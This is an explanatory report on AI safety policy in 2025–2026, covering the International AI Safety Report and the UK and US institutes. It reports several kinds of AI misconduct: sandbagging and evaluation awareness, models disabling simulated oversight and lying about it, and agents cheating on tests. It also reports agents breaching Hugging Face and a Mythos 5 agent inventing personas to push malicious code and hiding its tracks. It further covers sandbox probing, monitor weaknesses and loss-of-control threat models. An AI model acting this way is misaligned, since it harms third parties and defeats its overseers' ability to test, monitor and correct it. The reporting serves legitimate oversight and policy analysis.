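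The writers also wanted to help governments with what they called the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may adopt rules that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave people unprotected. The writers concentrated on the subjects where the science is weakest, because the dilemma is worst there. By that standard, an uncertain harm such as loss of control deserves a chapter more than a well-documented one such as bias, even if bias affects more people today.

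The second full report did not apply the standard strictly. Its first risk chapter covers scams, blackmail and fake sexual images, which the report describes as well-documented harms. The report's definition allows this, because an emerging risk can already be causing harm.

The events of late 2025 probably had little influence on the new scope. Bengio wrote that the scope followed "extensive consultation", and the planning phase ran from February to July, so the writers may well have chosen it before the first Key Update appeared.

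The edition's three parts cover what AI can do, the risks it poses and how to manage them. New features include forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute, and OECD scenarios for AI progress by 2030 that range from stagnation to acceleration. A new chapter covers society's ability to withstand and recover from AI-related harm.

### Risk chapters in three editions

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) divided the risks into 13 chapters, and the first full edition kept all of them under similar titles. The table shows what happened to each chapter through 2026, based on the contents pages of the three editions.

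| Risk | Interim, May 2024 | First full edition, January 2025 | Second full edition, February 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake content | Harm to individuals through fake content | Same title | AI-generated content and criminal activity | Kept and widened |
| Manipulation | Disinformation and manipulation of public opinion | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation | Kept and widened |
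| Cyberattacks | Cyber offence | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks | Kept |
| Biology and chemistry | Dual use science | Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks | Kept |
| Unreliable systems | Product functionality issues | Reliability issues | Reliability challenges | Kept |
| Bias | Bias and underrepresentation | Bias | None | No chapter, partly merged into reliability |
| Loss of control | Loss of control | Loss of control | Loss of control | Kept |
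| Work | Labour market risks | Labour market risks | Labour market impacts | Kept |
| Global divide | Global AI divide | Global AI R&D divide | None | No chapter |
| Market concentration | Market concentration and single points of failure | Same title | None | No chapter |
| Environment | Risks to the environment | Same title | None | No chapter |
| Privacy | Risks to privacy | Same title | None | No chapter, partly merged into reliability |
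| Copyright | Copyright infringement | Same title | None | No chapter |
| Human autonomy | None | None | Risks to human autonomy | Added |

The second full report dropped six chapters and added one. Open-weight models had their own chapter in the risk section in January 2025, but the second report covered them under risk management.

Some of the dropped chapters had been substantial. The one on the environment took up about 11 pages in January 2025, more than any other risk, including loss of control, so its removal looks like a deliberate change of scope rather than the trimming of a minor subject.

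### Dropped chapters and continuing concerns

Bias and privacy no longer have their own chapters in the 2026 report, but both still appear under reliability. The report lists biased medical information as an example of AI error and describes an agent that breaches a user's privacy by sending a private image to an outside service. These are malfunctions of particular systems. The chapter's summary does not cover the wider questions of whether AI treats some groups worse than others or how companies collect people's data.

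Market concentration is the clearest case of a continuing concern. In an interview with Transformer at the launch, Yoshua Bengio worried that AI could help companies create or preserve monopolies and help politicians hold on to power. He thought such problems received too little attention, yet the edition he had just published no longer had a chapter on them. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, nevertheless wrote in his foreword that the edition dealt with "concentration of power".

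The report's explanation for its narrower scope is also incomplete. It gave bias, the environment, privacy and copyright as examples of subjects covered in 2025 and now left out, but did not mention dropping market concentration or the global divide. It still included figures on who uses AI, which ranged from over half of working-age people in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates to under 10% in many poorer economies. The 2025 chapter on the global divide was instead about who develops AI.

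Copyright and the environment no longer have an obvious place. The summary mentions energy as something that might slow AI progress, not as a cause of environmental harm.

The second report added a chapter on human autonomy because people were using AI more, and in more personal ways. The number of people using ChatGPT each week rose from 200 million to 700 million in a year. Early studies suggested that relying on AI could weaken critical thinking, and that a small share of people who used AI companions became lonelier and less sociable. The chapter also covers part of an older worry, that people might gradually hand so many decisions to AI that they lose control without any system resisting them. British officials had described this in 2023 as one of two ways to lose control.

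The same growth in use helps explain why the chapter on manipulation covers more than before. Researchers had worried mainly about false stories spread to large audiences, but they were now also studying chatbots that flatter users or exploit their feelings.

The chapter on work reached a conclusion similar to the first Key Update's. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment. Other studies found that employment had fallen among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. On one online platform, writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release.

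Bias is the only subject that the UK institute, the US institute and the Report all gave less attention after the start of 2025. This might suggest political pressure on the scientists, but dividing the work with the UN panel better explains the Report's changes. The Report removed five other chapters at the same time and kept loss of control, which Lutnick had left out of the US institute's list of examples. However, the panel could not have made the omissions necessary.

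### Why autonomous cyberattacks "remain limited"

In November 2025, shortly before the deadline for new evidence, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which attackers had used Claude Code, the company's tool for programming with AI agents, to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion. People stepped in only at critical decision points. The attackers were allegedly a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

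If the estimate is right, the same number of people could in principle run five to ten times as many intrusions, unless the decisions they had to make themselves limited the number. The estimate came from the company whose product the attackers used, and "effort" is hard to measure. Still, a developer has little reason to exaggerate how much its model helped spies, except perhaps to advertise what the model can do.

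After the campaign, the 2026 International AI Safety Report still mainly concluded that fully autonomous attacks "remain limited", because AI systems could not reliably complete long, multi-stage attacks. Agents issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. Nobody had reported a real-world attack that AI carried out from start to finish. The conclusion rested on evidence published before December 2025, and results from later in 2026 made it out of date.

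Competition results supported both the alarm and the caution. The launch press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), highlighted an AI agent that placed in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition. More than 400 mostly human teams took part, so the agent finished in roughly twentieth place or better.

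The summary of the cyber chapter presents this result and the 77% from DARPA's contest as if both came from one event. In the chapter itself, the writers attribute only the 77% to DARPA. The finalists in DARPA's contest all used AI systems, so the other result probably came from a different competition, in which most competitors were human. The distinction matters because finding planted flaws is only one part of an attack.

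Results also depend heavily on the choice of competition. One AI system finished in the top 3% of a contest for school students but solved none of the challenges in a professional one. Agents that can read source code do not always perform as well when the code is hidden, as it often is from real attackers.

It was even harder to tell how much damage AI had caused. Data theft by ten major families of ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays, rose by about 93% in a year. The writers thought other factors probably contributed more to this rise than AI did, but that AI had very likely contributed to the growth in phishing and deepfake fraud. Bengio told Transformer that AI's ability to help hackers had grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block them.

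### Models that recognise a test

The second full report, published in February, described evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, with more confidence than the October Key Update. The Key Update had cited "a small number of studies". The February report stated that such behaviour had become more common, and that models now regularly identified test questions as tests. Neither publication gave an overall rate, so the size of the increase is unclear.

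In one experiment, researchers gave OpenAI's o3 questions from a test for dangerous capabilities and told it that a high score might lead developers to remove some of its knowledge. The model's written reasoning addressed whether the task was a test of its alignment and whether it should deliberately do badly so that people would deploy it. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use.

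A model that notices a question looks artificial, and recognises it as a test, may still answer honestly. The UK institute had searched its test records and found no model that stated an intention to underperform without being asked. The experiments with o3 show what can happen when researchers give a model a reason to underperform.

Even occasional cases are a problem for testing, because a developer cannot assume that a low score means low skill. This affects the chapters on weapons and cyberattacks as much as the one on loss of control. Researchers have trained models not to evade oversight, which reduces the behaviour but does not eliminate it. Penalising the behaviour can also teach a model to hide it better.

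In some experiments, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. Bengio said at the launch that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". The International AI Safety Report nevertheless concluded that models could not yet work independently for long enough, or resist shutdown well enough, to escape human control.

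Experts still disagreed, as they had in 2023, about how likely loss of control was. The International AI Safety Report therefore treated it as a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity. New evidence strengthened the case for studying the risk but did not settle the disagreement.

### The India summit and the missing American

The Office of the Chair published the edition two weeks before the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, which followed the meetings at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. Bengio did not expect a treaty, but hoped the summit would encourage informal coordination between countries. Axios (2025) had written the previous September that the American approach to the summit would send a major signal to other governments.

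The ministers who introduced the 2026 edition had different priorities from its writers. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, wrote about trust, adoption, security and growth, and used the word "safety" only when naming the Report. A year earlier, Kyle and his French counterpart had included the words "safety brings trust!" in their joint foreword, weeks before Kyle renamed the UK institute.

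Vaishnaw connected safety with inclusion and fair access to data and computing power. The International AI Safety Report had just dropped its chapter on the global AI divide, the one closest to his concerns, so the summit's host does not seem to have shaped the list of risks.

Bengio confirmed that the United States did not back the 2026 edition, and the membership of the advisory panel supports this. Saif M. Khan of the US Commerce Department had represented the country on the panels for the interim and first full editions. The other 29 countries all remained on the 2026 panel, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) gives 29 as the number of nations that nominated a member. Both Key Updates had given the number as 30, which suggests that the United States left after late November 2025, unless that figure was out of date.

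The change was easy to miss because the press release still referred to nominees from more than 30 "countries and international organisations". This was true, since the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations brought the total to 32.

Backing the Report means nominating someone to give technical comments, and no government has to accept the findings. *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, a commentary on the US decision, therefore overstates it as a refusal to join the international scientific consensus. The commentary considers the refusal worse because many leading AI companies are American. The US motive remains unclear, though the decision fits Vance's dismissal of "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris.

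American companies continued to review drafts. OpenAI, which was not listed as a reviewer in January 2025, joined them for the second full report.

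## The UK institute and AI agents acting without instruction, 2026

When the second International AI Safety Report came out in February 2026, AI systems could not reliably complete long cyberattacks by themselves. In April the UK institute tested one that sometimes could in a simulation. The institute had run its cyber tests mainly to learn how much AI might help human attackers. That summer, AI agents attacked real people and organisations without being told to, first during a test at OpenAI and then during one at the institute. The institute now also had to deal with the risk that a model would take the harmful step on its own.

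### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Those challenges test one skill at a time. The institute tested whether a model could combine many skills in a single attack by using a cyber range, a simulated computer network, called "The Last Ones". It imitated a company's network and had 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

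Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still making progress near that limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score. It failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates a site with industrial equipment. But it got stuck on the site's ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

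A real company would usually have been harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no staff looking for intruders and no defensive software. The model started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside. Testers had explicitly told the model to attack, so the result was evidence about misuse and did not show what the model would do without such an order.

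A few weeks later the AI Security Institute received a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference on The Last Ones could be partly luck, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before. A government that tests a model only once, before release, could miss such an improvement.

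### Faster doubling times

In May the institute also published a revised estimate of how quickly models were improving. The estimate uses the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a cyber time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 the institute estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which means the horizon would grow almost sixfold in a year instead of almost threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. The institute could not tell whether these results were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

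The tests had become too easy to settle that question. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. The institute had timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. It also limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep new results comparable with old ones, so the tests understated what the new models could do.

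The acceleration before Mythos Preview is better supported. The estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model was left out. Data from METR, a non-profit research group that measures time horizons for software work, implied a doubling time of 4.2 months.

Attackers without access to the best commercial models could still use open-weight ones. In July the AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

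### Agents that break the rules of a test

The AI Security Institute continued its loss-of-control research from 2025 alongside this work on misuse. In March it released tests of whether agents could break out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from other systems. In April it put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its own research platform. The institute reported that, despite the researchers' initial precautions, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, inferred the identity of a human operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The institute also published methods for testing whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

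On 21 July, the UK institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Each evaluation includes many runs, so this doesn't mean that models usually cheated. The US institute had found a few such cases in 2025 and treated them mainly as a measurement problem. But in July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke the rules of a test in a way that affected another company.

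### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. It disclosed on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems a few days earlier. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably broken in during a cyber evaluation, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August.

Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* lists the firm's earlier articles on the breach. One reported that a review of the attack had pointed to a lack of visibility into what the agents were doing. Another reported that Hugging Face had defended itself with GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that the US institute later found relatively resistant to hijacking.

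In the International AI Safety Report's terms, the breach was a malfunction, because no criminal had directed the agents.

### The institute's own 122 runs

On 28 July the UK institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. An agent in a cyber test had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source program. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. They then searched the records of the whole test. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes what they found.

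The test compared two cyber ranges, using seven models in 122 runs. The researchers gave the agents internet access, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run.

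Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about one in five of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models did so in none of their 44. But these events were not all independent, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind. The count of 19 therefore makes the behaviour look more common than it was.

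In the most serious case, the agent invented several people and used them to pressure a maintainer, one of the people in charge of the open-source program, to accept the malicious code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent tried to make its earlier activity look harmless. It also messaged real people and left instructions for other AI systems. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

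Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. The institute considered the deception a by-product of the agent's persistent attempts to complete a difficult task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended limits. That explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

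The institute accepted some of the blame. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Hugging Face had disclosed its own breach nine days before the first unsanctioned action in the British test. The institute also had no system designed to monitor the runs in real time. The actions began on 25 July, three days before the general security system raised an alarm. The institute wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

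Afterwards the institute tightened its controls on internet access and began introducing monitoring that could block an agent during a run. It also planned an outside review by METR. It described the incident and those at OpenAI and Anthropic as a "shift in the risk landscape". Until then, the main concern had been people misusing publicly available models. The institute now also warned about capable agents that exceed their authority inside laboratories, where they may have privileged access and fewer safeguards.

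### Testing whether a model will attack unprompted

The July incident was an accident, so researchers could not tell from it how often such behaviour would happen. In September the institute published a test designed to measure this. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra work in a simulation, without asking it to attack anything, and recorded whether it carried out a supply-chain attack. Such an attack reaches a target by tampering with something the target relies on, such as a software component.

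The AI Security Institute reported on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models.

In April the institute told Mythos Preview to attack and measured how far it got. In September it measured how often a model attacked without being told to while doing another task. The two problems need different remedies, because refusing dangerous requests protects against criminals but does little when a model carries out a harmless request in a harmful way.

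The increase may have occurred because GPT-6 Astra is more inclined to exceed its instructions, or because it is skilled enough to find ways to attack that the older models would have missed. The difference matters more to developers than to someone whose software the agent damages. Training a model to respect limits would address the first cause, but the second would grow as models become more capable.

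In September, Anthropic was not giving any organisation outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The institute therefore could not yet check whether the new model behaved better than Mythos 5, which had carried out most of the July actions. On 23 October, the institute published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had pursued its attack, and presented the incident as a failure of alignment as well as a lapse in security.

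### The hardest range and the limits of monitoring

On 1 December the institute returned to testing what models can do when told to attack. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a new range with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The testers told each model to take control of a fictional company's research network and left it to find its own method.

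GPT-6.2 Astra solved the institute's hardened cyber range in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

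The models designed experiments and built their own tools to get past the defences, behaviour the institute had not seen on its earlier ranges. This ability makes the models more useful to an attacker who lacks expertise. It also makes an agent with a legitimate job harder to contain, because the people who set its limits have to anticipate methods nobody has tried before.

The range differed from a well-run company's network. It had automated protection but no security team, one important Windows defence was turned off, and it used no cloud services, which most organisations rely on. A mistake in the network's set-up also gave the models an easier start than the designers had intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team, but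 he called the result a significant step up.

The institute considered the scores "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). More money or help from a human expert would probably improve them. But the test had no defenders and gave the models an easier start, so the scores could overstate how well the models would do in real attacks. They are a minimum only for what the models can do on a network like this one.

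A day later the institute published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report on whether people can still catch agents that misbehave. A common method is to have a second AI model review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and block anything harmful before it takes effect. An agent is "monitorable" to the extent that such checks would catch it misbehaving. In May the institute had warned that monitoring was likely to become harder unless developers acted. The report used tests of unreleased models to track the properties that monitoring depends on, and found that many were weakening, some faster than expected. This is a warning about the safeguard the institute had found missing from its own test in July, though it does not mean that monitors already fail.

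### The letter to the prime minister

A few days earlier, on 30 November, the government had published the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, in which the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), expressed a more general concern about control. They believed, while "highly uncertain", that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they also wrote that no reliable evidence showed that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

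Their main argument was about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a more capable one that then builds the next. It did not depend on cyberattacks. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reported some of their evidence. On an average day, the AI agents directed by each OpenAI researcher did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour working days, up from about half a day at the beginning of the year. At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of research tasks under human supervision in August, up from less than 1% in February.

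Danger could arise well before AI took over the whole process of developing new models. If agents write more code and run more experiments than people can check, a company has to let other AI systems check the work. Any mistake those systems miss may then affect the next model, which the company may also use for checking. People could gradually lose control this way without any agent breaking into anything.

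The directors acknowledged that much of the evidence came from the developers' own measurements. They also wrote that shortages of computing power and training data, or AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results, could slow progress. The letter therefore gives good reasons to prepare for a loss of control but doesn't show that one is likely.

### Do the tests reflect ordinary use?

The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators suspected the summer's incidents were a publicity stunt to show how powerful the developers' new tools were. That explanation fits the British case poorly, because the institute does not sell models and reporting the incident meant admitting that its own agents had troubled strangers for three days before it noticed.

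The test conditions are a better reason for doubt. The institute had switched off filters that protect the public versions and had never told the agents what they were not allowed to do online. An agent may also have thought that the people it was deceiving were part of the exercise, though the institute found mixed evidence on this. In separate tests that led to four incidents, Anthropic had told Claude that it was working in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the internet. Claude may therefore have mistaken the real internet for part of the simulation, which is different from being willing to harm real people.

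However, the agents attacked real organisations. An agent that cannot tell a simulation from the outside world is dangerous for that reason, however it would act if it could. Developers also use their most powerful models internally for months before release, as the directors told Burnham, so risky use can begin before the public versions and their filters exist.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic admitted Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour emerged only when staff were using it for ordinary work inside the company. Tests before release had missed it. Artificial tests can therefore make a model look safer than it is, as well as more dangerous.

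None of this shows how often agents misbehave in normal use. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million test records that an earlier scan had flagged, and found no case as severe as the four it already knew about. In the British test, Mythos 5 exceeded its limits in 9 of 43 runs. The two results are not directly comparable because Anthropic was looking only for severe cases, but they suggest that serious misbehaviour is rare overall and much more common when the task is hard, the agent has open internet access and safeguards are missing.

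The attacks on governments that autumn are weaker evidence of agents acting alone. Targets included the Canadian government, the European Commission and Britain's work and pensions ministry. Burnham said Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The term "AI-assisted" suggests that people directed the attacks, so the attacks mainly support the institute's older concern about misuse.

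### Loss of control as a security problem

The AI Security Institute's formal remit did not change in 2026. In October it still described its job as understanding advanced AI and developing ways to reduce its risks, and by late November it had not published a second Trends Report. But it was taking on a larger role in guiding developers. In October it set out technical practices that it thought developers urgently needed. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) described these as guidance on gaps in how companies train and evaluate models. In November the institute promised draft voluntary standards on monitoring, risk management and openness about automated research.

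The institute had never stopped studying loss of control, so the incidents did not revive that work. The July incident was not itself a loss of control, because staff regained control within about an hour of noticing it. Afterwards, the institute advised businesses to get the basics of cybersecurity right and be careful with code from strangers, which is conventional advice that applies whether the attacker is a person or a runaway agent.

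Before July, the institute could treat a high score in a cyber test as a measure of how much help a criminal might get, but after the incidents it also had to treat the score as a measure of how much damage an agent might do if it exceeded its instructions. The September test and the December report on monitoring directly address this second danger, which doesn't require a human attacker.

Ministers' priorities had also changed. Peter Kyle's letter of February 2025 mentioned risks from the models themselves only near the end. In November 2026 Burnham proposed four guardrails for an international agreement, and ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* quotes them in full. The first was that AI does what people want and that people can step in when it goes wrong. The fourth ended with keeping AI out of the hands of "bad actors".

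## The US institute under White House direction, 2026

The US institute lost two directors in 2026 and took its third name, but its official list of tasks barely changed from the one Howard Lutnick wrote in 2025. It kept testing frontier models, but in June the Trump administration reportedly stopped it from publishing its assessments. Cabinet and White House officials decided who could use the most capable American models, and the institute's testers seem to have had little say. Two former officials said that by November the institute's staff had been asked to report informally to the White House.

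### Two directors and three agreements

In April the institute got a new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher. The White House removed him after four days, partly because the administration disliked Anthropic, according to Transformer's July article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. An Associated Press story of 8 November, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), confirms that a director came and went within days but gives no reason.

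Chris Fall was director by 5 May, when NIST announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, wrote that the institute had renegotiated earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. The institute could now test the companies' models before and after release, and in classified settings. Specialists from other agencies could take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

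Developers often gave the testers versions with some or all of the safeguards removed. Testing a model that refuses every dangerous request shows little about what a criminal could do with it after getting around the refusals. The institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. The agreements covered national security in general, and Edwards mentions no particular harm named in them.

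Later in May the Commerce Department removed the description of the three agreements from its website without explanation, Transformer reported. The removal did not by itself cancel the agreements, and two unnamed people familiar with the institute's role told Transformer that its testing and research were continuing.

Fall resigned after a few months. He was still in charge of the institute in July, when Transformer published its article, but by early November the head of NIST was also its acting director.

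### Who decided on Mythos and Fable

In June the administration asked Anthropic to shut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for people outside the United States, and asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, according to Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos level performance*. Transformer describes the measure against Anthropic as export controls imposed by the Commerce Department, which would make it an order rather than a request.

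The underlying worry was misuse, which was also why Anthropic had kept the first Mythos model from the public. Selected partners did get access, and the model found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system and helped Mozilla find 271 flaws in an early version of the Firefox browser. A foreign intelligence service could use the same skill to attack. Officials were now treating American models as dangerous if foreigners used them, whereas in 2025 Lutnick had told the institute to look for dangers in foreign models that Americans might use.

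The institute seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the company took it offline. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. But the officials who weighed in on the government's first response were Lutnick, the treasury secretary Scott Bessent, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross and several others from the White House and the Commerce Department, according to Transformer, citing Politico. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

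Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little influence on what happened. The details should be treated with some caution, because accounts of closed meetings are often unreliable about who persuaded whom. The general conclusion is better supported, because the institute has never had the power to block or approve a release. By 25 July the UK institute was running Mythos 5 in its own tests, so the restriction on foreign access had ended by then or did not apply to British government testers.

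It is also unclear how much the restriction could achieve. The Chinese company Z.ai claimed that its GLM-5.2 model, which anyone can download, was as good as Mythos at cybersecurity. Mint reported that researchers found that with extra prompting, GLM-5.2 could match Mythos at finding bugs. The model still lagged behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's products in other tasks.

### What the institute could still publish

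Transformer reported that in June the administration stopped the institute from publishing its model assessments, but it did not name its source or say what reason officials gave. The November story supports the report. By August, according to ABC News, members of Congress were asking why the institute had suddenly stopped publishing its findings on how safely certain systems performed.

The institute continued to publish advice and methods, so the same story's claim that it had stopped publishing its research is too broad. In October it helped write guidance on AI agents that break their operators' rules. On 24 November it released NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on how to measure the difference AI makes to what people can do, and invited comments until 22 February. The halt seems to have covered the results for particular models.

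The halt may not have covered every model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so the institute must have published its assessment of it after that date. Either the halt began late in the month or it did not apply to Chinese models. If it exempted them, Americans could read their government's findings about Chinese models but not about the American models that far more of them use.

OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's accounts of Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute but none found by the US institute. Transformer took this as a sign that the UK institute was better at the work. But findings from classified tests would not appear in a company's public document, so secrecy may explain the difference as much as skill does. The two institutes also still worked together, and NIST lists a joint exercise in mid-2026.

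The halt removed a check on cabinet officials that had worked in 2025, when readers could compare Lutnick's claims about DeepSeek with the institute's scores. Nobody outside government could check the decision on Mythos and Fable this way.

### "Artificial" becomes "super"

President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September that the word "artificial" makes AI "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. On 29 September, he signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Agencies did not have to change old regulations, contracts or grants.

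Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system far more capable than people at almost everything. Trump's order, whose full text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, applies "super intelligence" to everything federal law already defined as artificial intelligence. That includes both Mythos 5 and a program that ranks job applications, so the term in the institute's name doesn't indicate which systems it studies.

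Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new legal definition that reflected the abilities of the latest systems. The adviser had to send the draft to the president but was not required to publish it, and only Congress could write it into statute. The old definition applies under the new name until Trump or Congress replaces it.

The order mentions no risk from AI. Trump argued that the old term undersold the technology, while Hindustan Times linked the change to public hostility. In a poll it cited, 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. Neither explanation concerns the institute's test findings.

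NIST complied quickly, retitling its general AI web page *Super intelligence* by 30 September. The institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) between the order and 16 October, when NIST used the name in announcing new guidance. NIST apparently did not announce the change separately. Replacing "AI" with "SI" in the old name would have produced "Center for SI Standards and Innovation". The chosen name keeps the letters "AI" in its acronym and puts innovation before standards.

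### The accord and the task force

On the day he signed the order, Trump had lunch at the White House with nearly two dozen technology leaders. Some of them agreed to a voluntary accord, promising to work with independent auditors who would assess whether AI systems worked as their designers intended. They also promised to try to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

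Both promises concern what the International AI Safety Report calls malfunctions. Lutnick's 2025 list had no equivalent for American models. The timing suggests that the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents prompted the promises. Trump still played down the danger in public, and he had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax".

The accord's weakness is enforcement. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and ABC News reported in November that his administration had not said how it would check whether they kept their promises.

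On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Its stated purpose was to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". It would also handle relations with consumers, religious organisations, critical infrastructure operators and AI companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the chief technology officer of the Department of War and the director of the federal personnel office. The force reports to Trump and Wiles.

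None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, where the institute sits, and Trump did not name a particular harm for the force to address. By early November, the White House had told the Associated Press that Trump had formally established the force and had commissioned a report on AI's risks from a different body, his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The White House provided this information instead of answering specific questions about the institute.

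### Where agents acting without instruction now appear

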